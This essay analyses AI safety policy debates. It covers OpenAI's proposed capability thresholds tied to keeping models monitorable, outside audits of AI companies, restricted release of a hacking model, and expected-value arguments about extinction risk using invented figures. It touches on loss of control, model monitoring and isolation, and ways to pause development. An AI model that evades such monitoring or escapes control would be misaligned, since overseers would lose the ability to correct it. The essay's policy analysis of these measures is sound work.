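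OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Each threshold would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

A common number would be useful to competitors who don't trust one another. But it would describe only the model, and much of what an AI agent can do depends on the software around it. For example, better software greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 but would not have changed its perplexity on a given text. OpenAI does say that developers should also use other tests.

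### Verification without teeth

By December, even governments and companies that opposed a slowdown had accepted some outside checking. Zuckerberg wants a larger and more varied set of independent evaluators. Trump's administration had secured a voluntary accord from six technology companies, and after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

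Accepting an auditor commits a company to very little until someone decides what happens after a bad report. thezvi's objections are mostly about this lack of commitment. He asks who will audit the risk assessments and who will decide whether they are good enough. He claims that Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy Californian law, separate from the policy it actually follows. Embedded evaluators were supposed to have access similar to an employee's, but he reports that companies have given them less, partly to protect trade secrets.

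Amodei's November proposals answer the question about consequences, at least on paper, by allowing regulators to block a model. The agreement between the positions does not extend to this power. Sceptics who want evaluators to expose exaggerated claims don't need it, and Huang would presumably oppose it. People who worry about extinction need it most, because learning that a system is dangerous protects nobody if its developer is allowed to continue.

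### Who gets the tools

Verification cannot settle whether to restrict powerful hacking models or distribute them widely. Anthropic restricted Mythos and chose who could use it for defense. Zuckerberg argues that the power and benefits of advanced AI should be widely distributed, and the case for resilience also supports wide distribution. Both sides want defenders to win, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more in the months between a model's restricted release and its wide availability.

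Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations run the same flawed software. If a new model is released to everyone immediately, 100 organisations fix the flaws each month, but attackers have the model from the first day. If only selected defenders can use it for the first six months, 40 organisations fix the flaws each month until general release, and 100 a month after that. Exposure is the total number of months, summed across all organisations, that each is unprotected while attackers have the model.

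- Immediate release gives 5,500 months of exposure.
- Restriction gives 3,280 if attackers have to wait the full six months.
- Restriction gives 7,680 if attackers get an equivalent model after one month, because they then face defenders who mostly have nothing comparable.

With these numbers, restriction does better only if it delays attackers by about four months or more. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months at hacking, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor either side. The result depends just as much on what defenders do with the delay. If nobody fixes anything during the six months, restriction only postpones the same 5,500 months of exposure by half a year.

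Developers can reduce this conflict by sharing the model's results instead of the model. Anthropic's free scanning service does this for open-source projects. A small project gets reports without handling a dangerous tool, and a criminal can't use the service on somebody else's network. The approach works less well for companies that won't send private code to an outsider, and the developer still decides who gets help first. Slowing development creates a milder version of the same problem, because defenders also have to wait longer for the next model.

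### A decision with a price

For an ordinary business risk, people can often agree on what to do without agreeing about AI. Suppose a company faces a possible loss of $20 million from an attack, and a security programme that costs $2 million would halve the loss. The programme pays if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The programme's expected savings exceed its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of the loss, *r* is the share of the loss that the programme prevents, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the programme. Here the programme costs $2 million and would prevent half of a $20 million loss, so it is worth funding if the chance of the loss is above 20%.

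A CISO who puts the chance at 30% expects the programme to save $3 million, for a net gain of $1 million after its $2 million cost. A finance director who thinks Mythos was mostly marketing might put the chance at 12%, which gives a saving of $1.2 million and a net loss of $800,000. Their disagreement then affects whether to fund the programme. If the finance director said 22%, both would expect a net gain, and they could approve the budget while still disagreeing about Mythos.

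Doubts about how well the programme works can matter more than doubts about the threat. If the programme prevents only a quarter of the loss, the chance of that loss must exceed 40% to justify it, so the CISO's estimate of 30% is no longer enough. Surveys have not yet shown how much loss the post-Mythos programmes prevent, so a careful board should question the share prevented (*r*) at least as hard as the chance of loss (*p*).

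The rule also assumes that the company can survive the loss. A company with $15 million in reserves would survive losing $10 million but not $20 million, so it might sensibly buy the programme even when the chance is well below 20%, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

### A loss without a price

The same formula gives very unstable answers for human extinction. Suppose a policy costs the world $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. All the values below are invented.

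| What counts as the loss | Size of the loss | The policy pays if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the world's economic output | $100 trillion | 10% |
| 8 billion lives at $1 million each | $8,000 trillion | 0.125% |
| 1,000 times as many lives, to include future generations | $8 million trillion | 0.000125% |

The threshold falls by a factor of 80,000 from the top row to the bottom, and no view in economics or ethics has enough agreement to settle which row to use. The probability is no more certain. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave anything from about 0.1% to about 40%, and Soares's estimate was well above that range. Better records of past attacks could narrow the dispute in the company's case, but there are no records of past extinctions to narrow this one.

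With a large enough loss, the formula also stops being useful for telling good policies from bad ones. Suppose that a national pause removes a tenth of the risk if other countries follow, but adds a tenth if a less careful country takes the lead. The formula multiplies both effects by the same enormous number, so the answer depends on which outcome is slightly more likely. People who agree entirely about the value of humanity's future can therefore reach opposite conclusions. The harm from delay is uncertain too. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a long delay would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

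None of this is a reason to ignore the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses general risk management to argue against dismissing extreme dangers. As its title suggests, the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Precautions such as embedded evaluators, incident reports and a tested way of pausing training cost little compared with a pause, and a government can cancel them if the fears prove unfounded. It would also learn more from them about whether it needs a pause. A decision to stop AI development for decades needs much stronger support than the last row of the table provides.

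### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics often complain that the existential position distracts people from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, discussed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). They exposed participants to narratives about existential risk and measured their concerns. Concern about catastrophic risks rose, but concern about current harms did not fall. If people had only a fixed amount of worry about AI, concern about current harms should have fallen.

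Survey respondents, however, can worry about two risks without choosing between them, while a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. The experiments do not show whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulation or which experts governments consult. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the same review cites, argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Their argument is compatible with the experimental results because it concerns institutions, whereas the experiments studied individuals.

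*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the premises of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT attracted it and the faster development then caused the fear. The claim that hype and investment distract from present harms also needs support, since companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper does acknowledge that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from such harms.

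Governments don't appear to have focused on extinction risk for long. Brookings notes that international AI conferences concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings welcomed the change because resources were limited, so it evidently believes that institutions face a trade-off, even if survey participants don't see one.

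Wording can also create an apparent disagreement. In early December, the NSA called AI companies' discoveries in cryptography part of a "significant threat", while the White House, in its statement on the accord, repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, but a reader who saw only the NSA's description would probably worry more than one who saw only the White House's.

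### Making disaster look routine

The operational framing faces the opposite charge, that it makes extreme risks look like routine tasks. thezvi accuses Amodei of this when describing the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the view that good engineering and moderate caution make AI risk acceptable. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the same about far more capable systems without explaining why he believes it.

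The framing could plausibly mislead. Every entry in a risk register needs an owner, a rating and a deadline, and loss of control over AI has no obvious owner inside a bank or a hospital. The security briefing written after Mythos addresses even hype, but its plan covers attacks on organisations. A board that has completed all 11 actions in the plan may feel that it has dealt with "AI risk", when it has dealt only with the risks that fit in a register. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test this, because they measured the effect of talking about extinction rather than patches.

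Defenders of the operational view can reply that people manage extreme hazards through routine procedures. Airlines, for example, use checklists to prevent crashes without treating crashes as minor. The Hugging Face break-in supports this view, since OpenAI could have stopped it earlier by following up an alarm. Amodei's first priority for the extra time a slower pace would provide is also operational, and includes better monitoring and isolation of models.

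Airlines wrote their checklists after studying many crashes, and they ground an aircraft when it fails a check. AI developers have had a few small accidents with systems much weaker than the ones that worry people most, and they are still working out what would make them stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out. An operational plan that doesn't answer that question makes extreme risk look routine. A plan can answer it by naming in advance the test result or incident that would halt the work, and the person with the authority to halt it.
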